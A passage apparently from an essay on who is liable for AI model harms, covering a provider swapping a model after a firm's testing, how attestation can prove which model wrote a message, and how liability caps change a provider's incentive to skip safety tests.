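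If the provider swapped the model after the firm had tested it, the same principle suggests that the provider is responsible. The firm's tests would be evidence of careful selection, and only the provider could have prevented the swap. But the firm may have to show which model wrote the message in question. A signed record from attested hardware can establish this, while a statistical audit can show only that some of the provider's answers came from another model.

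Liability also affects whether a provider skimps on safety testing, which no query or hash reveals. The model has the same hash whether the provider tested it for a week or a year. Suppose that skipping some tests saves the provider $1 million and raises the chance of a $200 million loss to others by one percentage point. If the provider is liable for the whole loss, skipping the tests adds $2 million to its expected liability, so it runs them. If its contracts and the law together cap its liability at $50 million, skipping the tests adds only $500,000, so it skips them.
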